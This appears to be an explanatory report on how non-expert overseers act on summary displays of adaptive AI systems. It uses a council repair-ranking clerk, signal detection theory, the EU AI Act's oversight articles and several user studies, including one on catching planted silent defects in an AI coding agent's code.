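# How non-expert overseers act on summary displays of adaptive AI systems

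## Overseers, summary displays and adaptive systems

Human oversight of artificial intelligence means that people watch an AI system while it works and step in when something goes wrong. Lawmakers and organisations rely on it to catch risks that technical safeguards miss. Overseers are often not AI specialists, and they usually see a summary display that condenses thousands of the system's actions into a few figures, warnings or short texts. Many of these systems are also adaptive, meaning that they change during use, so what an overseer has learned about one may no longer be true a few months later.

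For example, a clerk in a council housing office might oversee an AI system that ranks tenants' repair requests, such as leaks, dead boilers, damp and broken locks, by urgency. Repair crews work down the list, and every week the system relearns its ranking from the jobs they closed the week before. The clerk never sees this process. The screen shows an error rate (the share of visited jobs that the crews graded differently from the system), a trend line for that rate over the past months, and alerts when a figure leaves its normal range. The clerk can leave the system alone, correct a single case, roll back the last update, stop the system and rank by hand, or call a specialist. If the error rate rises from 4 to 6 per cent without an alert, the cause could be a fault in the last update or a wet week with some unusual jobs.

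### The terms

An *overseer* is a person whom an organisation assigns to watch an AI system in use and to step in when needed. A tenant who complains that her boiler has moved down the list may help the council, but she is not an overseer because nobody assigned her to watch the system. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) likewise defines oversight as requiring an organisation to designate the people, train them and give them a place in its structure.

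A *non-expert* is an overseer without specialist training in AI. The term doesn't describe how well the person knows the task or how much practice they have had with the particular system. A clerk with fifteen years in housing knows which reports of damp are dangerous, but may not know that retraining can improve a model on average while making it worse for one group of tenants. A data scientist on loan to the council would know about retraining but not which reports are dangerous. In their first month, neither will recognise a harmless jump in the error rate that comes after every bank holiday. Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues argued in *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (2024) that physicians with long experience of a disease are better placed to notice a system's wrong diagnoses. A volunteer in an online experiment may lack AI training, knowledge of the task and practice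 with the system.

A *summary display* is an interface that condenses many actions of a system into figures, alerts, selected examples or short texts, so a complete log of every ranking is not one. A *live display* is a summary display that updates while the system is running, as the clerk's screen does. A monthly report to the housing committee is also a summary, but it arrives after the fact. For both, a designer has chosen what to count and what to leave out, usually long before the fault that the overseer should catch occurs.

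An *adaptive system* changes its behaviour during use, through learning, feedback, updates or replanning. The repair ranking changes weekly, and a software agent that revises its plan halfway through a job changes within minutes. A fixed model can also get worse because the world around it has changed, which engineers call drift. The curve on the clerk's screen may then look the same as if the model itself had changed.

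An *intervention* is an act that changes what the system does or what results from it: correcting a case, taking control, rolling back an update, stopping the system, or escalating to someone else. Leaving the system alone is a decision but not an intervention, and it is often the right decision.

### The oversight loop

Gaube and colleagues model oversight as a control loop, like a thermostat's. The overseer monitors the system's work, assesses the risk against the goals of oversight, decides what to do, and intervenes. The effects show up in what the overseer monitors next.

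When the clerk reads the error rate on Tuesday, that is monitoring. The clerk then assesses the risk by working out whether the two extra points mean that a gas leak is queued behind a dripping tap, or only that the crews disagree about paintwork. Next, the clerk decides what to do, which may be nothing. If the clerk rolls back the update, the loop closes only when the clerk looks again and learns whether the rate has come down. This last step is difficult with a system that relearns every week, because the next relearning may change the ranking before the effect of the rollback is clear.

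The framework also lists what the loop requires. For monitoring, the relevant cues must reach the overseer in time, and the overseer must notice them and read them correctly. For intervention, the overseer must have the authority, skill, willingness and grasp of the situation needed to act, and the action must be feasible at that moment. If only the supplier may press the rollback button, the clerk lacks the authority to roll the system back. The clerk may be allowed to stop the system, but doing so on a Friday afternoon with nine hundred requests in the queue would be ruinous.

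This conceptual framework came out of a 2025 research seminar at Schloss Dagstuhl in Germany. The group applied its template to hiring, air traffic control, automated insulin delivery and medical diagnostics. In the hiring case, the group found a risk that two designated overseers would each leave the responsibility to the other. The group did not run an experiment with overseers, so the framework can help identify where oversight can fail but not how often it does.

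Gaube and colleagues divide oversight into layers. In *real-time oversight*, a person watches continuously and halts, changes or overrides single outputs before they do harm, as when a radiologist corrects an AI-generated report on one patient. In *systemic oversight*, a person looks across many tasks and recalibrates, redesigns or retrains the system, or changes the work around it; their example is a system designer who watches for drift. This longer-term oversight often relies on aggregate data gathered over days or weeks and aims to prevent future harm. Some harms are hard to see without such data; for example, an overseer can't tell from a single repair request that one estate waits longer than another. In the compliance layer, an officer enforces legal and contractual duties. One person can hold several of these roles.

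The clerk's job spans the framework's layers. Correcting a case belongs to real-time oversight, but the error rate and trend line are aggregate data, and rolling back an update is the kind of systemic act that the framework mostly gives to developers. A summary display can therefore give a non-expert the evidence and one of the controls that a developer would use, with less time to think. The display also supports some of the clerk's actions better than others. From an error rate, the clerk may suspect that the last update was bad, but cannot tell which tenant's request the system has misplaced. The framework lets overseers raise a flag to the systemic layer when a risk exceeds what they can handle. The clerk does this by calling a specialist, which helps only if someone answers.

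### Four conditions, and what a display can supply

A loop describes the work of oversight. Sterz and colleagues set out four conditions that determine whether a particular person is in a position to do that work. They start from the premise that the main purpose of oversight is to reduce risk, and hold that an overseer is effective if and only if all four conditions are met.

*Causal power* is the power to establish a sufficient causal connection to the relevant part of the world. The overseer must be able to make a real difference to the system or at least to its effects. A stop button that doesn't work does not provide this power, and neither does a correction that nobody downstream acts on. The paper's term for these is pseudo-options.

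*Epistemic access* is knowledge of the decision situation that is sufficient for the purpose, though not necessarily complete. It includes knowing what the system is doing, what could go wrong, which interventions exist, and what effect each would have.

*Self-control* means that the overseer can choose any course of action open to them and follow it through. Severe lack of sleep can take it away, and so can tedium. If watching a fleet of self-driving vehicles is so uneventful that an ordinary person's mind cannot help wandering, oversight fails to meet this condition, even if the overseer has good controls and good information.

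*Fitting intentions* means that the overseer wants to reduce the risks, with due regard to the other interests at stake. An overseer who no longer cares lacks fitting intentions, and using the override to discriminate is a worse failure.

On this account, a person is morally responsible if they have causal power, epistemic access and self-control, and the paper equates effectiveness with moral responsibility plus fitting intentions. If the clerk's screen left out the one fact that mattered, the clerk lacked epistemic access and so, on this account, was not responsible for the miss, even if the job description assigned that responsibility. Gaube and colleagues raise the same problem from the organisation's side, warning that poorly designed oversight can leave a person with responsibility for harm but without the means to prevent it.

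Judging by Sterz and colleagues' table of factors that help or hinder each condition, a display can support only two of the four, causal power and epistemic access. Every technical design feature in the table contributes to one or both of these. Intervention options give causal power, while explanations, readable inputs and outputs, and a preselection of cases to review improve epistemic access. No technical feature contributes to self-control or fitting intentions, which depend on such things as motivation, rest and job design. Training is the only factor they credit with helping all four conditions.

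The figures, trend lines and alerts in the summary part of a screen can provide only epistemic access. Causal power comes from the buttons next to them, if those buttons are connected to the system. Even the epistemic access is partial. It requires knowing what a rollback would do to tomorrow's list, but the clerk's display gives evidence only about the state of the ranking, and only some.

A display can also weaken conditions that it cannot provide. Overseers become less attentive when nothing happens on a screen for weeks. A person who sees the system's output before forming a view of the case tends to notice whatever agrees with it, so a clerk who reads the rank before the tenant's message may judge the message by the rank. If overseers must fill in a form to justify every override, some will stop overriding. A clerk whose manager counts closed jobs has a reason not to change a ranking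 that makes the clerk's work look good. The table is based on the reasoning of psychologists, lawyers, philosophers and computer scientists, who acknowledge that parts of the mapping still need considerable empirical research.

The two frameworks judge effective oversight differently, which matters for testing it. Sterz and colleagues define effectiveness by what the overseer is equipped to do, while Gaube and colleagues assess it by whether oversight reduces the likelihood and severity of harm. The two measures can disagree, because a well-equipped clerk can still miss a fault and one with a useless screen can succeed by luck. Examining what the overseer was equipped to do is better for finding out why oversight failed, but only results can establish that it worked.

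### Ironies, awareness and bias

The worry that people make poor supervisors of machines is much older than current AI. In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), Lisanne Bainbridge, a psychologist who studied the operators of industrial plants, argued that designers automate because they regard the human operator as unreliable, then leave that operator the tasks they could not work out how to automate. The operator has to watch for rare faults, which people do badly over long stretches, and has to take over in abnormal conditions, which call for more skill than routine work, after months without practice. AI has renewed the problem. Sterz and colleagues point to medical diagnostics, where the experts whose errors the system was meant to avoid end up supervising it. The housing clerk can stop the system and rank by hand, but that option is less useful after two years of automated ranking than on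 the first day, because the clerk is out of practice.

The engineer Mica Endsley developed the concept of *situation awareness*, with aircraft pilots as an early case. She describes three levels: perceiving the relevant elements of a situation, understanding what they mean together, and projecting what they will do next. The clerk perceives that the rate is 6 per cent. To understand it, the clerk would need to know that the rise comes entirely from heating jobs. To project what happens next, the clerk would need to foresee that the system will relearn from those same jobs at the end of the week and may carry the error forward. Summary displays help most with perception. A trend line is a weak basis for projection because it extends the past, and an adaptive system may not behave next month as it did before.

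*Automation bias* is the tendency to accept what an automated system says or does without enough checking. It leads people to follow wrong advice and to overlook problems the system has not flagged. As Sterz and colleagues explain, when a system works well nearly all the time, it is rational to turn one's attention to other tasks. If nothing bad follows, the habit can become what the human factors researchers Raja Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey called learned carelessness. A summary display gives people a second system to trust too much, because the display is itself automated. A clerk who distrusts the system's ranking may still take the absence of an alert as proof that nothing is wrong. People can also make the opposite error and override correct outputs because they trust the system too little or themselves too much.

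### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act requires that people can effectively oversee AI systems classed as high-risk while they are in use, to prevent or minimise risks to health, safety or fundamental rights. The consolidated text on the European Commission's *Article 14* page mentions "appropriate human-machine interface tools" as part of the design.

Strictly, Article 14 regulates the system and the way its provider hands it over. The provider must enable the overseers, so far as is appropriate and proportionate, to

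- understand the system's relevant capacities and limitations and monitor it, including for anomalies and unexpected performance;
- remain aware of automation bias;
- interpret the output correctly;
- decide not to use the system in a given situation, or disregard, override or reverse its output;
- intervene, or bring the system to a halt in a safe state through a stop button or something similar.

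The deployer, the organisation that uses the system, chooses the overseer. Under the text on the European Commission's *Article 26* page, deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support. They must also monitor the system and suspend its use when they have reason to think that it presents certain risks. Neither article requires a specialist in AI, so a non-expert can lawfully hold the post. But putting an unprepared council clerk in front of a dashboard is hard to reconcile with the wording.

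Of the four conditions, the list in Article 14 is strong on causal power and epistemic access. Sterz and colleagues found little in it that corresponds to fitting intentions. They also noted that the list is uneven, including both a stop button and a vague call for proper understanding, and that it omits the system's inputs. That omission is serious for the repair ranking, because a system that relearns from the crews' closed jobs can go wrong through its inputs alone.

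As of October 2026, the high-risk duties do not yet apply. According to the National Law Review, an amending regulation in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems under Annex III, the Act's list of high-risk uses, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027. The listed uses include employment, education, credit assessment, law enforcement and critical infrastructure. Housing repairs are not among those examples, but determining whether the clerk's system counts as high-risk would take a closer legal reading of the Annex.

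There is no settled way for an authority to check that oversight is effective. *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025), a position paper, considers options ranging from simple checklists to costly empirical studies of overseers at work. A checklist can confirm that an overseer has a stop button, but it takes an experiment to find out whether the overseer would press it at the right time.

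## What counts as a correct intervention and how it is measured

In an oversight experiment, the researcher must define a correct intervention before participants see the display. A *correct intervention* improves the outcome compared with leaving the system alone, uses a suitable action and comes in time. If intervening would not improve the outcome, the correct decision is to leave the system alone. Correctness depends on the state of the system, not on how worrying the display looked. For example, if wet weather raises the error rate and a clerk responds by rolling back a sound update, the intervention is wrong even though the clerk had a reason for it.

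Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, propose treating oversight as a detection problem. They argue that overseers must reliably detect errors, meaning inaccurate or unfair outputs. They apply signal detection theory to this task, a framework psychologists use for decisions made on noisy evidence. It measures separately how well people can tell errors from correct outputs and how readily they report an error.

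Inaccuracy is easier to score than unfairness, because a crew can visit the flat and check for a leak. Langer and colleagues point out that somebody must choose a standard of fairness before unfairness can be scored. Suppose tenants on one estate wait longer than tenants on another because the repairs they report are less urgent. A clerk who changes the ranking to even out the waits is right if the standard is equal waiting times, but wrong if it is equal treatment for equally urgent repairs.

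### Hits, misses and false alarms

Suppose the clerk decides once each working day whether to intervene or leave the ranking alone. Over 1,000 days, the ranking is faulty on 5 per cent of days. The clerk intervenes on 80 per cent of the faulty days and on 10 per cent of the sound ones.

| | Clerk intervenes | Clerk leaves the system alone |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty days (50) | 40 hits | 10 misses |
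| Sound days (950) | 95 false alarms | 855 correct rejections |

In the theory, a correct non-intervention is a "correct rejection". The clerk intervenes on 135 days and has good reason to on 40 of them, so about 30 per cent of the interventions are justified. The clerk catches four faults in five, and the percentage is low mostly because faults are rare. If half of all days were faulty, the same clerk would intervene on 450 days and be right on 400 of them, or 89 per cent.

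In signal detection theory, each day leaves the overseer with some amount of evidence that something is wrong. Faulty days produce more of it on average, but the amounts overlap, because a harmless wet week can look bad and some faults barely move the error rate. The overseer acts when the evidence passes a personal threshold, the *criterion*. The standard version of the theory assumes that the evidence follows a bell curve on faulty days and another of equal width on sound days. *Sensitivity*, written d′, is the distance between the centres of the two curves in standard deviations:

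d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

The function z turns a proportion into a position on a standard bell curve: half the curve lies below 0, and about 84 per cent lies below 1. For the clerk, z(0.80) is 0.84 and z(0.10) is −1.28, which makes d′ about 2.12. A d′ of zero means that the overseer can't tell faulty days from sound ones at all. The usual measure of the criterion is

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

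The measure c is the distance of the threshold from the midpoint between the curves. The clerk's c is 0.22, so the clerk requires slightly more evidence than the midpoint before acting. A negative c would mean acting on less evidence than the midpoint.

Hit rates are misleading without false-alarm rates. A person who intervened at random on nine days out of ten would catch about 45 of the 50 faults, five more than the clerk, but would also disturb a sound system 855 times and have a d′ of zero.

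An interface can shift the criterion without any detectable change in sensitivity. Benk and Miller (2026), in *Same Performance, Hidden Bias*, showed 290 lay participants sets of 16 words and asked whether a given theme was present. A control group worked without assistance. Three groups received a yes-or-no recommendation from GPT-4 that was right 70 per cent of the time. One group saw the recommendation on its own, one saw it with an explanation, and one had a tool for exploring other readings as well. A fifth group could explore the evidence but got no recommendation. Neither accuracy nor d′ differed significantly between the groups, but the criterion did. It was lower than the control group's by 0.19 with the recommendation on its own, by 0.34 with the explanation and by 0.21 with the exploration tool. The fifth group's criterion stayed close to the control group's.

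Benk and Miller call this a hidden bias and argue that interfaces should keep people's evidence standards stable. But stable standards are not obviously better, since a lower criterion helps anyone who starts out too cautious, and the baseline in their model was already high, at 1.16. Participants who knew more about the task had better sensitivity but shifted their criterion just as much, though they were still lay people rather than professionals. The experiment also differs from oversight of adaptive AI, because a hit meant finding a theme rather than catching an AI error, and participants had no summary display, live view or changing system.

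Studies define a hit differently. *Beyond AI advice* (2026) also uses d′ and c, but it counts accepting correct advice after first disagreeing with it as a hit, and accepting incorrect advice as a false alarm. For an overseer, accepting an incorrect output is a miss. Swapping the labels leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c, so "a liberal criterion" can mean eager to intervene in one paper and eager to accept the AI's advice in another. *Humans supervising Artificial intelligence* is closer to the clerk's job. It describes two online experiments in which people validated information that an AI system had extracted. Both the information they received beforehand and the design of what they saw during the task changed how well they found errors.

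### Where the threshold should lie

The best criterion depends on how common faults are and what each mistake costs. Take one day's evidence and divide the probability of seeing it on a faulty day by the probability of seeing it on a sound day. The result is the *likelihood ratio*. Acting is the cheaper choice, on average, when this ratio exceeds

((1 − p) / p) × (cost of a false alarm / cost of a miss)

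where p is the share of faulty days. The formula follows from weighing the two possible mistakes. Acting risks a false alarm, and the expected cost of that grows with the share of sound days and with how typical the evidence is of them. Waiting risks a miss, whose expected cost grows in the same way with the faulty days. The threshold lies where the two are equal.

*Statistical Detection v3.0 Summary* (2021), a set of lecture slides, gives a more general form of the rule. It measures the cost of a false alarm relative to a correct rejection, and the cost of a miss relative to a hit. This matters because hits have costs too. A justified rollback may still take up the clerk's morning, which makes acting a little less attractive than the simple formula suggests. *Decision making from economic and signal detection perspectives* (Lynn, Wormwood and colleagues, 2015) approaches the same problem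 through expected value. It multiplies the payoff of each of the four outcomes by how often that outcome occurs at a given criterion, then adds the results. The best criterion has the highest total.

If 5 per cent of days are faulty, (1 − p)/p is 19. When a miss is as bad as a false alarm, the clerk should act only on evidence that is at least 19 times as likely on a faulty day as on a sound one. When a miss is 19 times as bad, the two factors cancel, and any evidence that favours a fault is enough.

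| | Faults caught | Sound days disturbed | Interventions in 1,000 days | Justified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The clerk as observed | 80% | 10% | 135 | 30% |
| Best threshold, equal costs | 37% | 0.7% | 25 | 73% |
| Best threshold, a miss costs 19 times as much | 86% | 14% | 180 | 24% |

All three rows describe a person with a d′ of 2.12. If a miss and a false alarm are equally bad, this person's best policy misses nearly two-thirds of the faults, because catching more would mean intervening on too many days when nothing is wrong. If a miss is much worse than a false alarm, the best policy makes three unjustified interventions for every justified one. The clerk's own criterion would be ideal if a miss were about 12 times as bad as a false alarm.

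For this reason, a rise in interventions doesn't show that oversight has improved. Suppose a new screen raises the clerk's interventions from 135 to 180 by lowering the criterion, as in the last row. The result is slightly better if misses are much more harmful than false alarms, and worse if the two are equally harmful. In either case, the clerk's ability to spot faults hasn't changed. An evaluation therefore needs the hit rate, the false-alarm rate and a stated judgment of how harmful each mistake is. The council has probably never written down how many needless rollbacks it would accept to prevent one week of misranked gas leaks, but any criterion the clerk adopts implies a number.

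People are not good at finding the best criterion unaided. Lynn and colleagues report that people do not easily adapt when experiments vary the payoffs. *Dubious decision evidence and criterion flexibility in recognition memory* describes a model in which people place the criterion poorly because they misjudge the base rate, the payoffs, or how closely targets resemble the items that should be rejected. The clerk could misjudge all three, because nobody has told the clerk how often updates go bad, a miss mostly harms the tenants, and the clerk would need to see several faulty weeks to learn what one looks like.

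### Delay, the choice of action and harm from intervening

The two-by-two table records whether the clerk acted on a given day, but not how long the fault had been there. Suppose a bad update goes live on Monday and the clerk rolls it back on Thursday. Counting by day gives three misses and one hit, while counting by fault gives one hit and no misses. Researchers can avoid this ambiguity by reporting the time from the start of a fault to the intervention. Delay is particularly harmful in an adaptive system because rolling back the original update may no longer be enough after the next weekly relearning.

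The table also doesn't distinguish between kinds of intervention. Sterz and colleagues require an overseer to know what to do and when to do it, and a clerk can intervene at the right time but choose the wrong action. Moving one tenant's boiler back up the list helps that tenant but leaves a bad update in place for everyone else. Rolling back the update does nothing if the real fault is a crew grading its jobs carelessly. If only 30 of the clerk's 40 hits used an action that worked, the useful hit rate would be 60 per cent, not 80. Gaube and colleagues likewise list the efficacy of the available interventions among the factors that successful error detection depends on.

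Interventions can also do harm. A needless call to a specialist wastes an hour, while a needless shutdown leaves someone to sort the whole queue by hand. An overseer should therefore need less evidence to call a specialist than to shut the system down, and an experiment that offers only one way to intervene can't show whether people make that distinction. Outside the laboratory, it is hard to tell hits from false alarms afterwards, because once the clerk has rolled back an update, nobody sees what it would have done to next week's list. Experimenters avoid this problem by planting the faults themselves.

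### What to compare the overseer with

The simplest baseline is having no overseer. The ranking would then go wrong on 50 days, and no one would disturb it on the other 950. The clerk makes 105 mistakes (10 misses and 95 false alarms), so if all mistakes are equally bad, the council would do better without the clerk. The clerk becomes worth having when a miss is more than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm. If a miss is 19 times as bad, and a false alarm counts as one unit of harm, the clerk's mistakes total 285 units, compared with 950 with no overseer.

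Gaube and colleagues distinguish three increasingly demanding ways for oversight to reduce harm: taking over when the system fails, catching its errors, and what they call *synergy*, in which the person also leaves sound outputs alone. At its best, synergy lets the person and the system do better together than either would alone. The equal-cost clerk catches errors but falls well short of synergy.

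An automatic rule is a harder baseline for the clerk to beat. The council could program the system to undo its last update whenever the error rate passes some limit or a statistical test detects a change. Such a rule has hit and false-alarm rates, as any overseer does, and it is consistent from day to day. If the clerk only reads the same number and applies roughly the same limit, the rule can do the job for less money. The clerk has to add something the rule lacks, such as the knowledge that the past week was wet.

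The two can also work together. *Beyond AI advice* favours combining independent human and AI judgements over giving people an AI's advice. For the clerk, this would mean recording a judgement before seeing the alert. *Framing the fallibility of Computer-Aided Detection aids cancer detection* illustrates the problem with seeing the alert first. On images without a target, participants raised more false alarms when the computer aid was wrong than when they had no aid.

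The council can't tell from either comparison whether to buy a better screen or train the clerk better. To find out, a researcher can calculate the performance of an *ideal observer*, an imaginary overseer who sees only the display, knows how often faults occur and how serious each kind of mistake is, and makes the best possible use of every figure. Training can't prevent the mistakes that even the ideal observer makes, because the information needed to avoid them isn't on the screen.

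Suppose a miss counts 19 times as much as a false alarm, and the ideal observer reaches a d′ of 3 with the clerk's display. Its errors would still add up to about 127 units, compared with the clerk's 285. About 147 units of the difference arise because the clerk doesn't use all the information in the display, and only 11 because the clerk's criterion is slightly off. Training, or a clearer layout of the same figures, could remove much of this difference. But if the ideal observer reached a d′ of only 2.2, its errors would add up to about 258 units. The clerk would then already be close to the best performance the display allows, and the council would need to put different information on the screen.

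Researchers already use part of this method in the laboratory. *Stimulus uncertainty and relative reward rates determine adaptive responding in perceptual decision-making*, an animal study, computed the criterion that would earn the most reward, given the fitted evidence and the rewards on offer, and used it as a benchmark for the animals' choices. This isolates the reward lost to a badly placed criterion. Finding the best performance a display allows is harder, because the researcher must know what the display looks like under every relevant fault. This is feasible when the researcher plants the faults. But if a system relearns every week, next year's faults may look different on the display, in which case an ideal observer built from last year's faults would no longer be optimal.

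### Proxies for correct intervention

Planting faults and waiting for people to find them is slow, so researchers often measure something easier. These measures can help explain the results of a planted-fault test, but none of them can replace the test.

Comprehension questions test whether people understand the display. Poor answers are much more informative than good ones. A clerk who can't say what the error rate measures will struggle to use it, but one who explains it perfectly when asked may still not look at it when it matters.

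Situation-awareness probes come closer to the overseer's job. In the best-known method, the experimenter freezes a simulation, blanks the screens and asks participants what is happening and what will happen next. Their answers can distinguish an overseer who never saw a change from one who saw it and misunderstood it. But participants learn from the questions where to look, and they don't have to decide whether to act.

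Trust scales have a different weakness. No score is right or wrong until we know how good the system is, because the same high trust that is accurate for a sound system is dangerous for a faulty one. In signal detection terms, trust probably shifts the criterion, since people who trust a system want more evidence before they intervene. A display that lowers trust may therefore produce more interventions without making anyone better at spotting faults.

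The remaining measures are the overseer's confidence and signs of attention, such as gaze and activity. One recent experiment measured all of these alongside actual detection.

### The "Looks Fine to Me" experiment

For *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) first interviewed 12 regular users of generative AI. Several said they checked little as long as the result seemed to work, and some had noticed their own lapses only after something went visibly wrong. In the main experiment, 36 people aged 19 to 35 worked with an AI coding agent. All knew at least basic Python, and 6 rated themselves beginners, 23 intermediate and 7 advanced.

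Each participant completed six short tasks in two rounds of three. In each task, the agent wrote a function, such as one that added up a gym member's charges. The participant could read and edit the code, run it on invented examples, question the agent and run a set of automatic checks. The code had to pass the checks before the participant could hand it over, but participants were warned in the instructions that the checks covered only basic functionality. In each round, the agent's first version was correct in one task, had a *silent defect* that passed the checks in another, and had a *visible failure* in the third, where the checks failed and a comment revealed the problem. In the billing task, the silent defect made the program ignore refunds instead of subtracting them.

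Participants resolved 28 of the 71 silent defects with usable results, or 39 per cent. The rate varied from 8 per cent on the hardest task to 75 per cent on billing. The paper describes participants as readily identifying the visible failures but gives no rate for them. A high rate would mean little, since nobody could move on until the checks passed. The paper also does not report how often participants tried to repair code that was already correct. Without this false-alarm rate, d′ and the criterion cannot be calculated from the hit rate.

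Participants' confidence barely indicated whether they had detected a defect. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 34 of the 43 rated cases where a silent defect went unresolved. Average confidence was 4.30 for resolved defects and 4.12 for unresolved ones in the first round, and 4.22 and 3.94 in the second. Participants saw the results of their first three solutions between the rounds, but the study found no evidence that this made their confidence better calibrated.

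Activity was little better as a measure. In 65 of the 71 cases participants did some checking beyond the compulsory checks, so by a simple count of effort nearly everyone was overseeing the agent. In 23 cases this extra checking was generic, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to check its own work. In 40 it addressed a risk specific to the task, and in 35 of those it produced evidence that exposed the defect. Participants recognised the defect in 30 of those 35 cases, missing it in the other five despite having the evidence on screen, and fixed it in 26. Two more defects were resolved in other ways.

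The amount of typing and mouse movement did not distinguish success from failure either, but the time spent pausing did. Participants spent 62 per cent of the time without typing on tasks where they resolved the defect, compared with 43 per cent on tasks where they missed it. An activity log would record these pauses as inactivity. Participants also spent longer on tasks where they caught the defect (10.8 minutes, compared with 5.8), though some of the extra time may be a result of finding it, since they then had to repair it.

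Dissanayake and colleagues found no consistent link between gaze and success. Across the whole group, successful tasks had fewer eye fixations per minute. But when they compared the two tasks within the 16 participants who caught one silent defect and missed the other, the successful tasks had more. Heart and breathing measures showed no reliable difference.

Participants' own ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were somewhat informative. The same 16 people rated themselves nearly a full point more thorough, on average, on the task where they caught the defect. But the ratings could not be compared between people, because one person's 4 could involve less checking than another's 3. The scale therefore cannot be used to pick the better overseer.

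Programming experience was more closely related to detection than confidence was. Beginners resolved 17 per cent of the silent defects (two of twelve), intermediate programmers 39 per cent and advanced programmers 57 per cent. Experience with AI agents had no detectable effect. This is consistent with the idea that knowledge of the task, rather than practice with the tool, helps people find such errors, but the beginners' figure is based on only twelve defects.

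Success rose from 28 per cent in the first round to 51 per cent in the second. Participants were no more likely to do extra checking, but they were more likely to recognise a defect, which suggests that they had become better at checking. They may also have become more suspicious, as one participant said they had after learning that a solution had failed. A false-alarm rate would have helped to distinguish better checking from greater suspicion.

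A visible failure may have sharpened participants' attention for a short time. They resolved 12 of 24 silent defects that came directly after a visible failure, but 1 of 11 when a correct task came in between. Only six people were in the second group, and the finding is reported as suggestive.

The automatic checks produce the simplest kind of summary display, a single pass or fail for several tests. An ideal observer who saw only that result would have had to guess which code had silent defects, because code with those defects passed just as correct code did. One who also read the code could have found them all. Participants had both, so their misses come from how they used the evidence. Most overseers with a summary display are worse off, because they cannot open the full record with one click. The study also differs from the clerk's situation in that participants knew the subject, reviewed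 finished code rather than a running system, and worked with an agent whose behaviour did not change through use.

### Fault rates, session length and sample size

Four of the six tasks in "Looks Fine to Me" began with defective code. Two of the four that initially passed the checks were defective, so someone who distrusted every pass would have been right half the time. Faults are much rarer in most working systems, which changes both the share of interventions that are justified and how much evidence an overseer should require before intervening. If misses and false alarms are equally bad, the best threshold for intervening is a likelihood ratio of 1 when half of cases are faulty and 19 when 5 per cent are. An overseer with a d′ of 2.12 who adapted perfectly to both rates would catch 86 per cent of faults at the first and 37 per cent at the second, despite being equally able to tell faulty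 cases from sound ones.

Experimenters plant so many faults partly because a realistic fault rate would make sessions too long. In Benk and Miller's study, a decision took between 29 and 49 seconds on average, depending on the interface. At that pace, a participant would need between 8 and 13 hours to make 1,000 decisions with a realistic 50 faults. Their participants made 20 decisions and typically finished in 35 minutes. A session that short can't show the decline in attention over a long watch, which researchers also study with signal detection theory, as in *Beyond detection rate*. It is also too short for people to grow used to a system that has worked for months, or for the system to change from what they learned about it.

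Individual scores are very uncertain when each person sees only a few faults. An overseer who catches 8 faults out of 10 has an observed hit rate of 80 per cent, but the 95 per cent confidence interval runs from about 44 to 97 per cent. Even if the false-alarm rate is known to be exactly 10 per cent, d′ could lie anywhere between about 1.1 and 3.2. If an overseer catches all 10, d′ cannot be calculated because z of 100 per cent is infinite, so researchers have to apply a correction, which affects the score more when there are fewer trials. Testing more people makes the group average more reliable, but an organisation that wants to know whether one clerk is ready to oversee the ranking would need to test that clerk on far more faults.

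A study with an inflated fault rate is still useful if it reports the raw counts for faulty and sound periods separately. Readers can then calculate d′ and the criterion. From these they can estimate how many faults people would miss and how many false alarms they would raise at a more realistic fault rate, given how harmful each kind of error is in the reader's own setting. The estimate assumes that people are as sensitive to rare faults as to frequent ones, which only longer experiments with rarer faults can test.

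## What aggregate figures reveal and hide

Even an ideal observer is limited by what the display contains, which is often mostly aggregate figures such as averages, rates, trend lines and tables that split a rate by group. Adding up the cases reveals some faults that can't be seen otherwise, but it hides others.

### Patterns and single cases

Unequal treatment of groups, such as longer waits on one estate, often shows up only in aggregate. *On Bias in Detecting Bias* (Jakob, Shechter and colleagues, 2026) explains that single cases are weak evidence of discrimination because observers often have no comparable case from another group, and because group membership tends to correlate with other things that could explain the outcome. A slow decline in performance is just as hard to see case by case. If the error rate rises by 0.1 percentage points a week, each week adds one mistake per thousand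 jobs, and no single job looks unusual.

A single dangerous action barely affects an aggregate. If the system ranks a gas leak as a cosmetic complaint, the error rate over 1,000 jobs rises by 0.1 points, the same as if it had misranked a squeaky door. A clerk who read the request would see the danger at once. The display could count dangerous misrankings separately, but only for dangers the designer anticipated.

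Some unfairness is visible in a single case if there is something suitable to compare it with. Biewer, Baum and colleagues (2023) imagine a university employee who oversees a system that scores PhD applicants, and they design a monitor to help her. It applies this rule to a real applicant and similar hypothetical ones:

difference between the scores ≤ f(difference between the applicants)

The function f sets the largest gap in scores that a given difference between applicants can justify. In the repair ranking, identical reports of damp from two estates should get almost the same urgency. The monitor could flag a violation even if both estates did equally well on average. But someone has to decide what counts as a small difference between two requests, which is harder for damp than for exam grades.

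Dodge, Liao and colleagues studied both model-wide and case-specific unfairness in *Explaining Models* (2019). They trained a model to predict reoffending from US court data with a known racial bias, and asked more than 160 online workers to judge its fairness. Some of the explanations shown to the workers described the whole model, and others justified one prediction, for example by stating that it would change if the defendant's race did. The results suggest that different styles of explanation expose different fairness problems. However, the workers only judged fairness and had no system to correct or stop.

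People may concentrate on single cases even when their job is to oversee the whole system. In the workshops for *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (2025), most participants asked to oversee an AI that graded student tests began by grading the tests themselves and comparing results. They considered extreme cases important, such as tests with zero or full marks. Checking individual tests can catch a badly graded one, but it is a poor way to find out that the system marks one group of students slightly too low.

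### How an average hides a group

Suppose the clerk's error rate covers 1,000 visited requests, 100 of them from one estate. After an update, the estate's error rate rises from 4 to 13 per cent, while the rate for all other requests falls to 3 per cent.

| | Requests | Errors before | Errors after |
|---|---|---|---|
| The estate | 100 | 4 (4%) | 13 (13%) |
| Everyone else | 900 | 36 (4%) | 27 (3%) |
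| All tenants | 1,000 | 40 (4%) | 40 (4%) |

The overall error rate stays the same, although a tenth of the requests now account for a third of the errors. A learning procedure that only minimises total errors would score the two situations equally. Even if nothing had improved elsewhere, the overall rate would have risen only to 4.9 per cent, which the clerk could easily attribute to chance.

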